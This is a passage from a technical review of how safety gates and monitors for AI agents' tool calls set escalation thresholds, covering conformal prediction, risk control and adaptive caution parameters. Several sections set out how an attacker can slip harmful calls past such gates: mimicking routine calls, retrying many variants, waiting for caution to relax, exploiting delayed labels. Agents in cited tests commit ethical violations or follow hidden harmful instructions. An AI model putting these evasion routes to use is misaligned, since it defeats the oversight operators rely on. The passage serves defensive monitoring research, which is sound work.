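*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea from single decisions to sequences of actions. The agent learns from an expert's recorded actions in one environment and sees only the situations that the expert passes through in a new one. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops at the first step where any of a small set of other policies that fit them would act differently. With enough data, it rarely stops in the old environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. The regret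 measure covers only the steps before the agent stops, so it leaves out the damage from stopping halfway through an operation that the agent should have finished. The method also needs an expert who already works safely in the new environment.

### Using unfamiliarity to trigger escalation

A simpler alternative is to measure how far each input lies from the training data and escalate the most distant ones. On familiar data, distance is a poor substitute for confidence. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared how well different scores detected its mistakes. Confidence had an AUC of 0.923, and distance from the predicted class's average features had 0.822. Combining distance with two confidence-based scores gave only 0.881. With the error rate guaranteed to be at most 5%, adding distance lowered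 the share of inputs handled automatically from about 85% to 81%. Gogulapati used one simple distance measure, one training run and no shifted images, so distance may well help more on shifted data.

When the data shift, an unfamiliarity score is better than calibration error for choosing which cases to escalate, because calibration error is a single number for a whole set of cases. Suppose a gate allows 10,000 calls that all score below 0.01, and that each missed harmful call adds 100 to the loss and each review adds 1. Of these calls, 9,500 are familiar and 0.1% of them are harmful, while 500 are of a new kind and 4% of them are harmful. Allowing everything lets through 29.5 harmful calls on average, for a loss of 2,950. Calibration error measured on the familiar traffic gives no reason to change the threshold. Escalating the 500 unfamiliar calls adds 500 to the loss but prevents 20 misses,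 so the total falls to 1,450. If the new kind were as safe as the old, the same 500 reviews would prevent a loss of only 50.

Unfamiliarity is therefore the better basis for choosing cases, but only if enough unfamiliar calls are dangerous, which here means more than one in a hundred. Escalating unfamiliar calls is the cautious choice until operators have labelled enough of them to rule out such a rate. Operators should escalate these calls in addition to those already escalated because of the monitor's own probability, since most ordinary mistakes occur on familiar inputs. The unfamiliarity score offers little protection against an attacker who makes a harmful call look like the routine calls in the training data. Looking for disagreement between several monitors, or for clusters in recent traffic, is more likely to catch such calls.

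## Setting an escalation threshold with conformal prediction

A gate can rank calls by probability of harm, by unfamiliarity or by disagreement between monitors, but it still needs a threshold for escalation. The cost formulas give one only if the scores are true probabilities, and on attacks they usually aren't. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from labelled cases. It guarantees a chosen error rate for any monitor, calibrated or not, if the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The new case is then no more likely than any labelled case to be the hardest.

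### From labelled cases to actions

In split conformal prediction, operators set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training the monitor. For each case they compute a misfit, which is one minus the probability the monitor gave to the true label. A harmful call scored 0.90 has a misfit of 0.10, and a harmless call with the same score has a misfit of 0.90. The operators choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the misfits and take

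$$q = \text{the } k\text{th smallest misfit}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a new call, the prediction set contains every label whose misfit is at most $q$. The true label's misfit is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among the old and new misfits, so the conformal coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least $1-\alpha$. The gate allows the call if the set is {harmless}, blocks it if the set is {harmful}, and escalates it if the set contains both labels or neither.

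With 999 labelled cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, $q$ is the 950th smallest misfit. Suppose a poor monitor often gives the true label a low probability, so that $q$ is 0.95. Both labels then fit any call scored between 0.05 and 0.95, and the gate escalates all of them. For a better monitor, $q$ might be 0.30. The gate then allows calls scored up to 0.30 and blocks those scored 0.70 or above. Neither label fits the calls in between, so their label sets are empty and the gate escalates them too. There can't be many of these calls, because an empty set never contains the true label and so counts towards the 5% of errors allowed. A less reliable monitor therefore leads to more escalation, as the original proposal intended, without anyone having to measure its calibration error.

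When harm is rare, however, this guarantee may not protect against it. Monitor A, from the first section, scores every call 0.02, and 2% of the calls are harmful. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $q$ is 0.02 and every set is {harmless}. The sets contain the true label 98% of the time, more than the required 95%, but the gate allows every harmful call.

### Limiting the share of harmful calls that get through

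The solution is to calibrate on harmful cases alone. Suppose the operators have 999 of them, sorted by the monitor's score for harm. These scores leave 1,000 positions where a new score could fall, and a new harmful call is equally likely to land in any of them if it is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Ten of the positions lie below the tenth smallest score, so if the gate allows only calls that score below it, a harmful call has at most a 1% chance of getting through. For $n$ harmful cases and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$.

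The rule depends only on the order of the scores, so it handles the two monitors for which the calibration error was misleading. Monitor A's threshold is 0.02, and no call scores below that, so the gate escalates everything. Monitor B gives harmful calls 0.04 and harmless ones 0.01, so the gate escalates only the harmful ones. Temperature scaling would change the threshold but not which calls the gate allows.

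With 50 harmful cases, the gate can't allow any call at the 1% level, because a new harmful call has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of scoring below all of them. The gate needs at least 99 cases before it can allow anything. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that predict when machines need maintenance, hit the same limit with 50 calibration engines, but with the opposite result. Its guarantee limits unnecessary abstentions instead of misses, so with too few engines the monitor never abstains. A safety gate should therefore calibrate against misses, so that a shortage of data makes it stricter.

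Other fields already use the harmful-class version. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) compares an aircraft's predicted state with the nearest recorded unsafe and safe states, and sets the alarm threshold for a chosen miss rate. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on recordings of a robot spilling a bottle to bound the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill. For AI agents that use tools, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a similar average guarantee per violation, but notes that this guarantee can be vacuous.

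A bound on the share of harmful calls that the gate misses does not limit the share of allowed calls that are harmful. Suppose the threshold allows 1% of harmful calls and 20% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 calls are harmful, the gate allows 1 harmful call and 1,980 harmless ones, so 0.05% of the allowed calls are harmful. If an attack campaign raises the number of harmful calls to 5,000, the gate allows 50 harmful calls and 1,000 harmless ones, so 4.8% of the allowed calls are harmful, although the miss rate is still 1%. With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 1 for a review, the calls allowed during the campaign cause a loss of 5,000, while reviewing all 1,050 of them would have caused a loss of 1,050.

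The advantage is that the bound still holds if the rate of harm changes, as long as harmful calls look the same as before. The operators still have to choose $\alpha$ by weighing missed harmful calls against reviews. With 100 harmful calls a day, raising $\alpha$ from 1% to 5% allows about four more to be missed each day, which makes sense only if it saves more than 400 reviews.

### Limiting an average loss

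Conformal risk control extends the method from errors to losses of different sizes. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on labelled case $i$ when the gate allows every call that scores at most $t$. This loss must never fall as $t$ rises, and it can't exceed a known maximum $B$. The operators choose the largest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on that case is at most $\alpha$. The method needs more labelled cases when the worst possible loss is large. If a missed harmful call has a loss of 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per call, keeping the term $B/(n+1)$ alone within $\alpha$ takes at least 999 labelled cases.

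*CORA* (2026) uses this method for agents that operate a phone's screen. The loss is 1 if the gate lets the agent take a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.01$, CORA's stated aim is that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula bounds harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions. If the gate allows only a tenth of the proposals, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful. If only 0.5% of proposals are harmful, the gate can allow every proposal and still meet the limit.

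*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies risk control to a pair of models. The first model scores each possible answer. If one answer leads all the others by more than a calibrated margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, a stronger or more cautious model, or a person, chooses among the answers within that margin of the top score. The scores can be arbitrary numbers, and the method needs no access to the models' internals.

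In one test, GPT-4.1 nano answered four-option questions about common misconceptions and could defer to the larger GPT-4.1. The small model alone reached 55.9% accuracy, and the larger model reached 83.3%. Here $\alpha$ limits how far accuracy may fall below the larger model's. Overman and Bayati calibrated the margin on 400 questions and tested it on 284 for each of 30 random splits.

| Allowed drop in accuracy | Accuracy | Sent to the larger model | Gain over random routing at equal cost |
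|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 62.1% | 28% | −1.1 points |
| 15 points | 71.4% | 45% | 2.9 points |
| 10 points | 76.6% | 62% | 3.1 points |
| 5 points | 80.6% | 79% | 1.6 points |

Average accuracy stayed within every limit. But the small model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, so the system did little better than one that sent questions to the larger model at random, and under a tight limit it had to send most of them. A second test used 3,552 prompts, each with a pair of replies in which the more helpful one was less safe. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness and ignored safety. The average safety loss again stayed within every limit. The reviewer was a rule applied to the human annotators' severity labels, so it never made a mistake.

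### Limiting errors among the cases a gate decides

An operator may care most about the error rate among the calls the gate decides without escalating. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives a medical example, a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe when it chooses surgery. Ordinary risk control doesn't cover the error rate among unescalated calls, because changing the threshold can raise or lower it, depending on whether the next decision the gate accepts is wrong or correct.

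Whether a target is achievable depends on the monitor's ranking and the rate of harm. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, derive a condition which, for a gate with a rate of harm $\pi$, becomes

$$\frac{\text{share of harmless calls allowed}}{\text{share of harmful calls allowed}} \ge \frac{\pi(1-\alpha)}{(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

The gate in the campaign example allows 20% of harmless calls and 1% of harmful ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 20. To keep harmful calls to at most 1% of allowed calls, this ratio must be at least 1 when 1% of all calls are harmful, and at least 99 when half of them are.

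Uddin and Bauer tested a gate that reads a question and decides whether a cheap model can answer it instead of GPT-4. A routing decision failed if the cheap model was wrong and GPT-4 was right. On school mathematics problems, at most 30% of the questions sent to the cheap model were allowed to fail. A threshold tuned on validation data sent 60% of the questions to the cheap model, with a failure rate of 31.7%. A threshold based on an upper confidence bound sent 37%, with a failure rate of 28.0%. The gate ranked questions only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.578), so it had to escalate most of them to stay within the limit.

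Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same kind of bound to decide when a language model should answer. They fix a list of thresholds in advance, divide $\delta$ among the bounds as Lazem and Teahan did, and choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one that meets the target. In their experiments, they try every score in the calibration data as a threshold without dividing $\delta$ among them, which departs from the proof.

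The advance list matters because a threshold chosen for its good results may only have been lucky. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show this in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* for a published rule that adds 0.8 for each wrong answer accepted, subtracts 0.2 for each right one, and picks the loosest threshold with a total of −1 or less. The target error rate is 20%. In their example, the most confident tenth of answers are right, the next tenth are wrong, the next 40% are right and the rest are wrong. With 25 calibration cases, the error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%. They calculated this rate exactly, and the cases are exchangeable, so the excess isn't due to chance in a test set or to distribution shift.

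A second counterexample from the same paper shows that even a valid certificate can mislead. A model is wrong 40% of the time, whatever its confidence, and the target is again 20%. The operators check 20 labelled cases. If all 20 are right (a probability of about 1 in 27,000), the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 13.9% and the rule passes. If any are wrong, the rule fails and the system accepts nothing. The 95% confidence statement is correct because the procedure almost never certifies this model, but whenever the system does accept answers, 40% of them are wrong.

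The 95% therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the times it certifies nothing, and is not the probability that a certified rule is good. If a team tested 100 monitors that all fell short of the target, it could certify five of them on average, and all five certificates would be wrong. Dong and Shinnou's results fit this pattern. With a target of 5% and the tighter of their two bounds, most models had error rates of about 4%, but two weak models exceeded the target. One passed in only 14 of 100 random splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%, and the other passed in only one, with an error rate of 5.7%. An operator should be most suspicious of a certificate that took many attempts to get.

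To avoid choosing a threshold that meets the target only by chance, Wang, Ye and colleagues first certify a strict threshold on separate data, then loosen it by a limited number of calibration cases. The strict threshold must leave enough margin below the target to cover the most errors the added cases could cause. On a common-sense test with a 20% error target, loosening the threshold raised the share of questions one model could answer alone from 67% to 78%. The added answers were wrong 23% of the time, but the error rate across all the answers it gave alone was only 7.8%. The method was still very cautious, because the model could have answered every question with a 16% error rate, which is within the target. An older method that tests fixed thresholds one by one accepted more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

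### A gate for models that agree on a wrong answer

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate exam questions with ten possible answers. The models exchanged arguments over four rounds and gave a probability for each answer. A gate then averaged the probabilities and formed a conformal set of answers for each question, with 95% coverage. It acted if the set held one answer and passed the question to a human if it held several or none.

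After the last round, all the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 test questions. A system that stops when the models agree would have acted on all of these wrong answers. The table shows how often the conformal set contained several answers, in which case the question goes to a human.

| Subject | Unanimous and wrong, escalated | Unanimous and correct, escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
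| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The gate caught 480 wrong answers but also sent about 1,100 correct ones to a human. That is worthwhile if catching a wrong answer is worth more than about three reviews. In law, where the models were least accurate, the gate escalated nearly everything, so a human would have done almost all the work. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of 35 wrong answers. Those 35 were about 5% of the questions, so the gate could let nearly all of them through and still have roughly 95% coverage.

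Simpler rules did about as well. A gate that escalated whenever the top answer's average probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong answers and escalated 26.8% of the correct ones. The conformal method adds a guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, but it doesn't identify errors better than the scores it starts from. For a yes-or-no monitor, the shortlist isn't useful, because any shortlist with more than one label contains both.

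The guarantee also applies only to a round fixed in advance. Stopping at the first round with a single answer gives the system several chances to act on a mistake. A gate that rechecks an escalated call up to four times and allows it as soon as one check permits it would have the same problem. If each check misses 1% of harmful calls, the four together could miss up to 4%. To restore the 1% limit, the operators could calibrate each check at 0.25%, which requires at least 399 harmful cases instead of 99.

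### Coverage and the automation rate

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) separates conformal coverage from how often a system acts and how often it is wrong when it does. Suppose a gate allows calls scored below 0.01, blocks those above 0.80 and escalates the rest, which make up 20% of traffic. An escalated call counts towards coverage if its prediction set contains both labels, but as an error if the set is empty. Coverage is therefore 20 percentage points higher if all the escalated calls have two-label sets than if they all have empty ones, although the gate does the same thing with every call.

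Many actions can also be wrong even when coverage of each class is high. Zwart calibrated predictions of chemical toxicity separately for toxic and harmless compounds, with a coverage target of 90% for each. On one of the twelve toxicity tests, coverage was about 92% for harmless compounds and 93% for toxic ones. But there were almost six times as many harmless compounds as toxic ones. Of all compounds, 7.0% were harmless but labelled only "toxic", and 10.6% were toxic and labelled only "toxic", so about 40% of the "toxic" verdicts were wrong. A gate that blocked calls on such verdicts would often block harmless ones while meeting both coverage targets.

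Coverage also varies with the calibration sample. The guaranteed 90% is an average over all the samples operators might have drawn, but they deploy a gate based on just one. Zwart compares standard calibration with two corrections, one that makes a shortfall in coverage unlikely and another that is more conservative, over 100 random splits for each of the twelve toxicity tests.

| Calibration | Average coverage | Splits below 90% | Compounds given a single label |
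|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.7% | 30.5% | 52% |
| Zwart's correction | 95.1% | 6.8% | 40% |
| More conservative correction | 98.6% | 0.5% | 22% |

For the gate calibrated on 999 harmful calls, the long-run miss rate averages 1% over possible calibration samples, but it exceeds 1% for about 46% of them. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the operators should use the fifth smallest score as the threshold instead of the tenth. This added protection against an unlucky sample means that fewer calls are handled automatically and that calibration needs at least 299 harmful calls instead of 99.

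No similar formula exists for the automation rate or the error rate among the gate's decisions, because both depend on how the scores are distributed. Zwart therefore recommends fixing the thresholds on one labelled sample and measuring both rates on a second. Operators can also use the second sample to predict, with a margin of error, how many reviews the next thousand calls will need.

### When the average hides a group, or an attacker breaks it

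A gate can meet its overall limit while missing many harmful calls of one kind. Suppose 90% of the harmful calibration cases are jailbreaks, of which the gate misses 0.2%, and 10% are instructions hidden in documents, of which it misses 8.2%. Its overall miss rate is 1%. If hidden instructions become the usual attack, the overall rate rises towards 8.2%, even though the gate handles each kind as well as before. Uddin and Bauer make the same point about their routing test, where some topics could have failure rates above the overall limit.

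The conformal guarantee does not hold for new attacks, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The earlier attacker, who tries 100 versions of each call, would get about 63% of the calls past a gate that misses 1% of ordinary harmful calls, if the versions succeed independently.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) presents a detector with conformal guarantees for jailbreaks spread over several messages, along with an automated attacker for evaluation. Calibrating on such an attacker's conversations can give a guarantee for further conversations by the same attacker, but not for conversations by a person who uses different methods.

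Another option is to limit what an undetected attack can achieve. ConfGuard compares each maintenance prediction with bounds based partly on the machine's recent predictions. An attacker who tampers with the sensor data undetected can shift the prediction only by a limited amount. A gate on tool calls could similarly cap the number of files an agent may delete without review, whatever the monitor's score.

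### Reweighting for known shifts and calibrating by group

Under covariate shift, operators can restore the guarantee by weighting the old cases, much as they can when estimating calibration error. Each harmful calibration case $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ proportional to how much more common its kind of input has become. If $p_i$ is that case's score, the gate can allow a new call with score $p$ and weight $w$ when

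$$\sum_{i:\,p_i \le p} w_i + w \;\le\; \alpha\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w\right).$$

With equal weights, this rule sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score. Now suppose that 199 of the 999 harmful cases are deletions, and that deletions have grown from about 20% of harmful calls to 50%. Each deletion gets a weight of 2.5 and each other case 0.625. For a new deletion, the right side is 10, so the old cases scoring at or below it can weigh at most 7.5 in total. If the lowest-scoring old cases are all deletions, only three can score at or below the new call instead of nine, and the threshold falls from the tenth smallest score to the fourth. The unequal weights also make the 999 cases only about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones.

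The operators can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic, because under covariate shift the harmful share of each kind of call stays the same. Reweighting still fails for kinds of attack with no labelled examples and for familiar inputs that attackers have made more dangerous.

A simpler option is to calibrate only on cases like those the gate will face. In a second study, on how well compounds dissolve in water, Zwart planned for fat-soluble compounds and so calibrated only on those. This avoids estimating weights but discards the labels for all other cases.

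Calibrating each group separately prevents good results in one group from hiding misses in another. To meet a 1% limit on average, each group needs at least 99 harmful cases, so a gate with separate thresholds for 20 tools needs at least 1,980. The gate must also identify a call's group before deciding whether to escalate it. This is easy for tools but usually impossible for attack types, which reviewers identify only afterwards. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) faces the same problem with medical images, where the groups depend on the patient's actual disease. It therefore tests a policy's rate of harmful errors among severe cases in each group after the fact, and refuses to certify any group that fails.

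The operators can calculate a threshold for each known type of attack and use the lowest for every call. This limits the average miss rate for each known type without requiring the gate to recognise it, but if the monitor gives one type low scores, the gate may have to escalate almost everything. The guarantee doesn't cover a type that nobody has labelled. Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as errors are found, so they can respond to an unlabelled type only after reviewers have found some of the misses.

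## Adjusting caution during deployment from observed errors

Operators set every threshold described so far from labelled cases collected in advance, so it can be wrong for new kinds of traffic. A gate can instead adjust its threshold as it runs, becoming stricter after a harmful call gets through and relaxing while none does. This requires no assumption about how new calls resemble old ones, but the gate can respond only to harm that has already happened and that someone has noticed.

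### Adaptive conformal inference

With 999 harmful cases and a target miss rate of 1%, the conformal threshold was the tenth smallest score. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target in such calculations with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after each outcome. They use it for prediction sets, but the same update works for the gate's threshold:

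$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is still the 1% target, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the gate missed the $t$-th harmful call and 0 if it caught it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.005. One miss lowers the working rate from 1% to 0.505%, and the threshold drops to the fifth smallest score. A second miss immediately afterwards lowers the rate to 0.01%, and the gate stops allowing any calls. Each harmful call it then catches raises the rate by 0.005 percentage points, so after 18 catches the gate starts to allow the lowest-scoring calls again. If 1% of calls are harmful, that takes about 1,800 calls.

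The long-run guarantee comes from adding up these updates. A gate that allows nothing cannot miss anything, so the working rate never falls below $-\gamma$, and the number of misses among $T$ harmful calls is at most

$$\alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With the values above, the gate lets through at most 1% of the harmful calls plus three. Gibbs and Candès prove a two-sided version, in which the realised error rate converges to the target from above or below. The proof makes no assumptions about where the calls come from, so the bound also holds against an attacker who studies the gate before each call. In the last section, such an attacker got about 63% of harmful calls past a fixed threshold. This gate would let through at most 13 of 1,000, because it would escalate nearly everything throughout the attack.

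The step size determines how quickly the gate reacts. With a step of 0.0005, the gate stops allowing calls after 19 misses in a row. With a step of 0.05, it stops after one miss and must then catch 81 harmful calls before it allows calls again. In theory, larger steps work better when the data shift faster, but operators rarely know in advance how fast the data will shift. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, describe the method as highly sensitive to step size, since small steps adapt slowly and large ones can make the coverage unstable.

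Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices and election results, with a coverage target of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold missed the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. On county results from the 2020 US election, ordered from east to west, coverage fell around changes of time zone with the fixed threshold but not with the adaptive one. In both tests the true answer arrived after each prediction, and the paper leaves delayed answers as an open problem.

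A gate might also meet its target of missing exactly 1% of harmful calls on average while swinging between allowing too much and escalating everything. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, respond to this criticism with a method that runs several copies of the update, each with its own step size, and favours the copies that have done best recently. They found no sign of such swings in their experiments.

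A well-chosen threshold cannot fix an outdated monitor. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) tested methods on simulated data whose pattern changed abruptly twice, again with a 90% coverage target. One method set its threshold mainly from recent errors but fitted its model to all past data equally. It reached 89.1% coverage, but its prediction intervals were 72% wider than those of a slow benchmark that also discounted old data when fitting its model. A much faster method, which updated both its model and its threshold, reached only 87.6% because its threshold took several steps to catch up after each change. For a gate, wider intervals correspond to more escalation, so a monitor that no longer detects current attacks needs retraining as well as a stricter threshold.

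### A caution parameter that follows losses

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extend the idea from prediction sets to decisions. A single number $\lambda$ ranks the possible decision rules by how cautious they are, and it changes after each case according to the loss $\ell_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. If a larger $\lambda$ means more caution (the reverse of their convention), the update is

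$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

For the tool-call gate, let the allow threshold be $0.01(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0$ the gate allows calls that score below 0.01, and at $\lambda = 1$ it allows none. The loss is 1 when the gate allows a harmful call (a violation) and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a target $\alpha$ of 1% of all calls, one violation adds 0.099 to $\lambda$, which lowers the threshold by about a tenth of its value at $\lambda = 0$. Each call without a violation subtracts 0.001, so 99 such calls undo one violation. A larger step size increases both changes in proportion, so this ratio stays the same.

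A 1% target is too lax for this gate. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed harmful call and 1 for a review, allowing harm in 1% of calls loses an average of 1 per call, the same as escalating every call. The rule also tends to let harm rise to the target. Even if the monitor could hold harm to 0.1% with few reviews, $\lambda$ would keep falling until harm approached 1%.

The rule adjusts $\lambda$ using only the losses that follow from the monitor's decisions, so it doesn't matter that ECE can't show whether scores are too high or too low. If scores are too high, little harm gets through and $\lambda$ falls. If they are too low, $\lambda$ rises once the harm appears. The method doesn't require useful predictions. In a simulation of share trading by Lekeufack and colleagues, it kept trading losses within the chosen limit even though the predicted returns were negatively correlated with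 the actual ones.

The guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe", meaning that some value of $\lambda$ keeps the average loss over a fixed number of steps within the target, whatever happens. The condition allows several steps because some systems cannot become safe at once. For example, a robot may need a moment to change course.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with a target average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size they tried, the robot hit someone, although its average distance was 3.3 metres. With larger steps it reacted in time and hit nobody. It reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds, while a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to avoid predicted positions took at least 24 seconds and had collisions at every step size. The test used a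 single video, but the collision at the smallest step size shows that a system can meet an average target and still cause the accident the target was meant to prevent.

### Overseers that penalise departures from a safe action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same update to AI agents that choose among several actions. The agent scores each action $a$ for usefulness, $U(a)$. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also score each action, and one action $a_0$ serves as a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The system takes the action with the highest value of

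$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \lvert q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \rvert,$$

where $q_i(a)$ is overseer $i$'s score. Suppose an action has a usefulness of 8 and the baseline 3, and three overseers' scores for the two differ by 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is $5\lambda$, so the system takes the action while $\lambda$ is below 1 and the baseline from then on. Overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, because any difference from the baseline counts. This has the odd effect of also penalising an action that every overseer considers safer than the baseline.

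The method needs a baseline that never causes a loss, and at least one overseer must score each other action differently from it. With finitely many situations and actions, there is then a level $\bar\lambda$ at which the system always takes the baseline. If $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$, no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over the first $n$ cases is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

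With $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound allows 11 violations on top of the 1% target. Violations can therefore make up to 12% of the first 100 cases and up to 1.1% of the first 11,000.

Poor overseers increase this allowance. If harmful actions are at most 5 points more useful than the baseline, and the overseers' scores for them differ from the baseline's by at least 5 in total, then $\lambda = 1$ is enough to exclude them all. If the scores differ by only 0.5, it may take $\lambda = 10$, and the allowance grows from 11 violations to 101. Less reliable overseers therefore lead automatically to more caution, as the original proposal intended, but finding out how much caution is needed may require the system to cause harm.

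Escalating to a human meets the first condition only if the human never errs. Suppose that during an attack half of all calls are harmful, and reviewers miss one in ten of the harmful ones. Then even a gate that escalates every call lets harm through in 5% of calls, so no value of $\lambda$ can hold that rate to 1%.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one type of misconduct, such as dishonesty. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful action available. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

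| Rule | Target | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | none | 0% | 35.0 |
| Adjusted caution | 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Adjusted caution | 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Adjusted caution | 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | none | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The small overshoots at 5% and 10% are consistent with the bound, since 100 steps are too few for the early violations to average out. With the loosest target, the agent earned about as much as it did without oversight and committed far fewer violations. But the conditions were ideal. The controller never had to wait for a label, because another Sonnet model counted the violations for every action immediately, and the baseline could not fail, because it was by definition the action with the fewest violations. Realised rates also stayed close to their targets in a second experiment, where an agent that sometimes had hidden harmful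 instructions repaired software.

### What a long-run average permits

Overman and Bayati show that the early violations can actually occur by constructing a case in which every action is harmful until $\lambda$ has risen far enough. This happens with the tool-call gate if $\lambda$ starts at 0 and an attacker has harmful calls that the monitor scores close to zero. The gate then allows the first 11. Starting at $\lambda = 1$ avoids nearly all of these violations, because the bound then permits only one beyond the target. But the gate escalates almost everything at first and reaches its normal threshold only after 1,000 safe calls.

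A patient attacker can wait for caution to relax. The update puts no lower limit on $\lambda$, so after 10,000 safe calls, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to −9 and the allow threshold rises to 0.10. The attacker can then send 102 harmful calls in a row before the gate stops allowing them. Harmful calls make up 1.01% of the 10,102 total, which is within the bound.

Operators should therefore not let $\lambda$ fall below zero. This keeps the threshold at or below 0.01 and does not weaken the upper bound on harm. The attacker can still send 11 harmful calls, wait for 1,089 safe ones and start again, so that exactly 1% of calls are harmful in the long run.

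Limiting the average loss does not protect against a single catastrophe. A loss of 1 produces the same update whether the agent deleted one branch or all the company's backups, and the gate becomes stricter only afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare disasters and recommend separate checks on individual actions. For a tool-call gate, that means escalating the worst irreversible actions whatever the value of $\lambda$.

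The rule can also relax during an attack. While the gate escalates everything, good reviewers stop the harmful calls, so no loss occurs and $\lambda$ falls. Even if the reviewers found 50 harmful calls with scores close to zero in the past hour, the update counts them all as safe.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

The update assumes the operators learn the outcome of each call before the next one. If every label arrives 500 calls late, the attacker can send 500 harmful calls before the first one affects the threshold. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of at most $D$ cases adds at most $D$ violations, so the allowance in the earlier example grows from 11 to 511. The long-run rate still converges to the target, but the attack may be over by then.

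Wrong labels do more lasting damage, unless the errors are random and average out over time. Suppose reviewers check the allowed calls afterwards and recognise only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as in Anthropic's test. The rule would hold recorded harm at 1%, but the true rate would be 7.4%.

Most allowed calls have no label, which is the selective-labels problem again. If the operators count every unlabelled call as safe, $\lambda$ falls with each one and the gate relaxes, even though nobody has checked those calls. Random audits, weighted as before, can correct this. If reviewers audit 5% of allowed calls, the operators enter a loss of 20 for each harmful call found and 0 for every other call. These entries are right on average, but $\lambda$ jumps by 2 whenever an audit finds harm and drifts down the rest of the time. Overman and Bayati's bound for random errors doesn't account for how rare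 harm is. At 95% confidence, it would guarantee that the effect of this noise is below one percentage point only after about six million calls.

### Tightening at once and relaxing after an audit

A safer rule raises $\lambda$ immediately after any confirmed harm, whether an audit found it or a user reported it, but lowers $\lambda$ only when an audited call proves harmless. Unlabelled calls leave $\lambda$ unchanged. With 5% of calls audited, offsetting the increase from one violation takes 99 harmless audited calls, or about 1,980 calls in total. The long-run bound then applies to the audited calls. Because these are chosen at random, harm should occur at about the same rate among the other calls.

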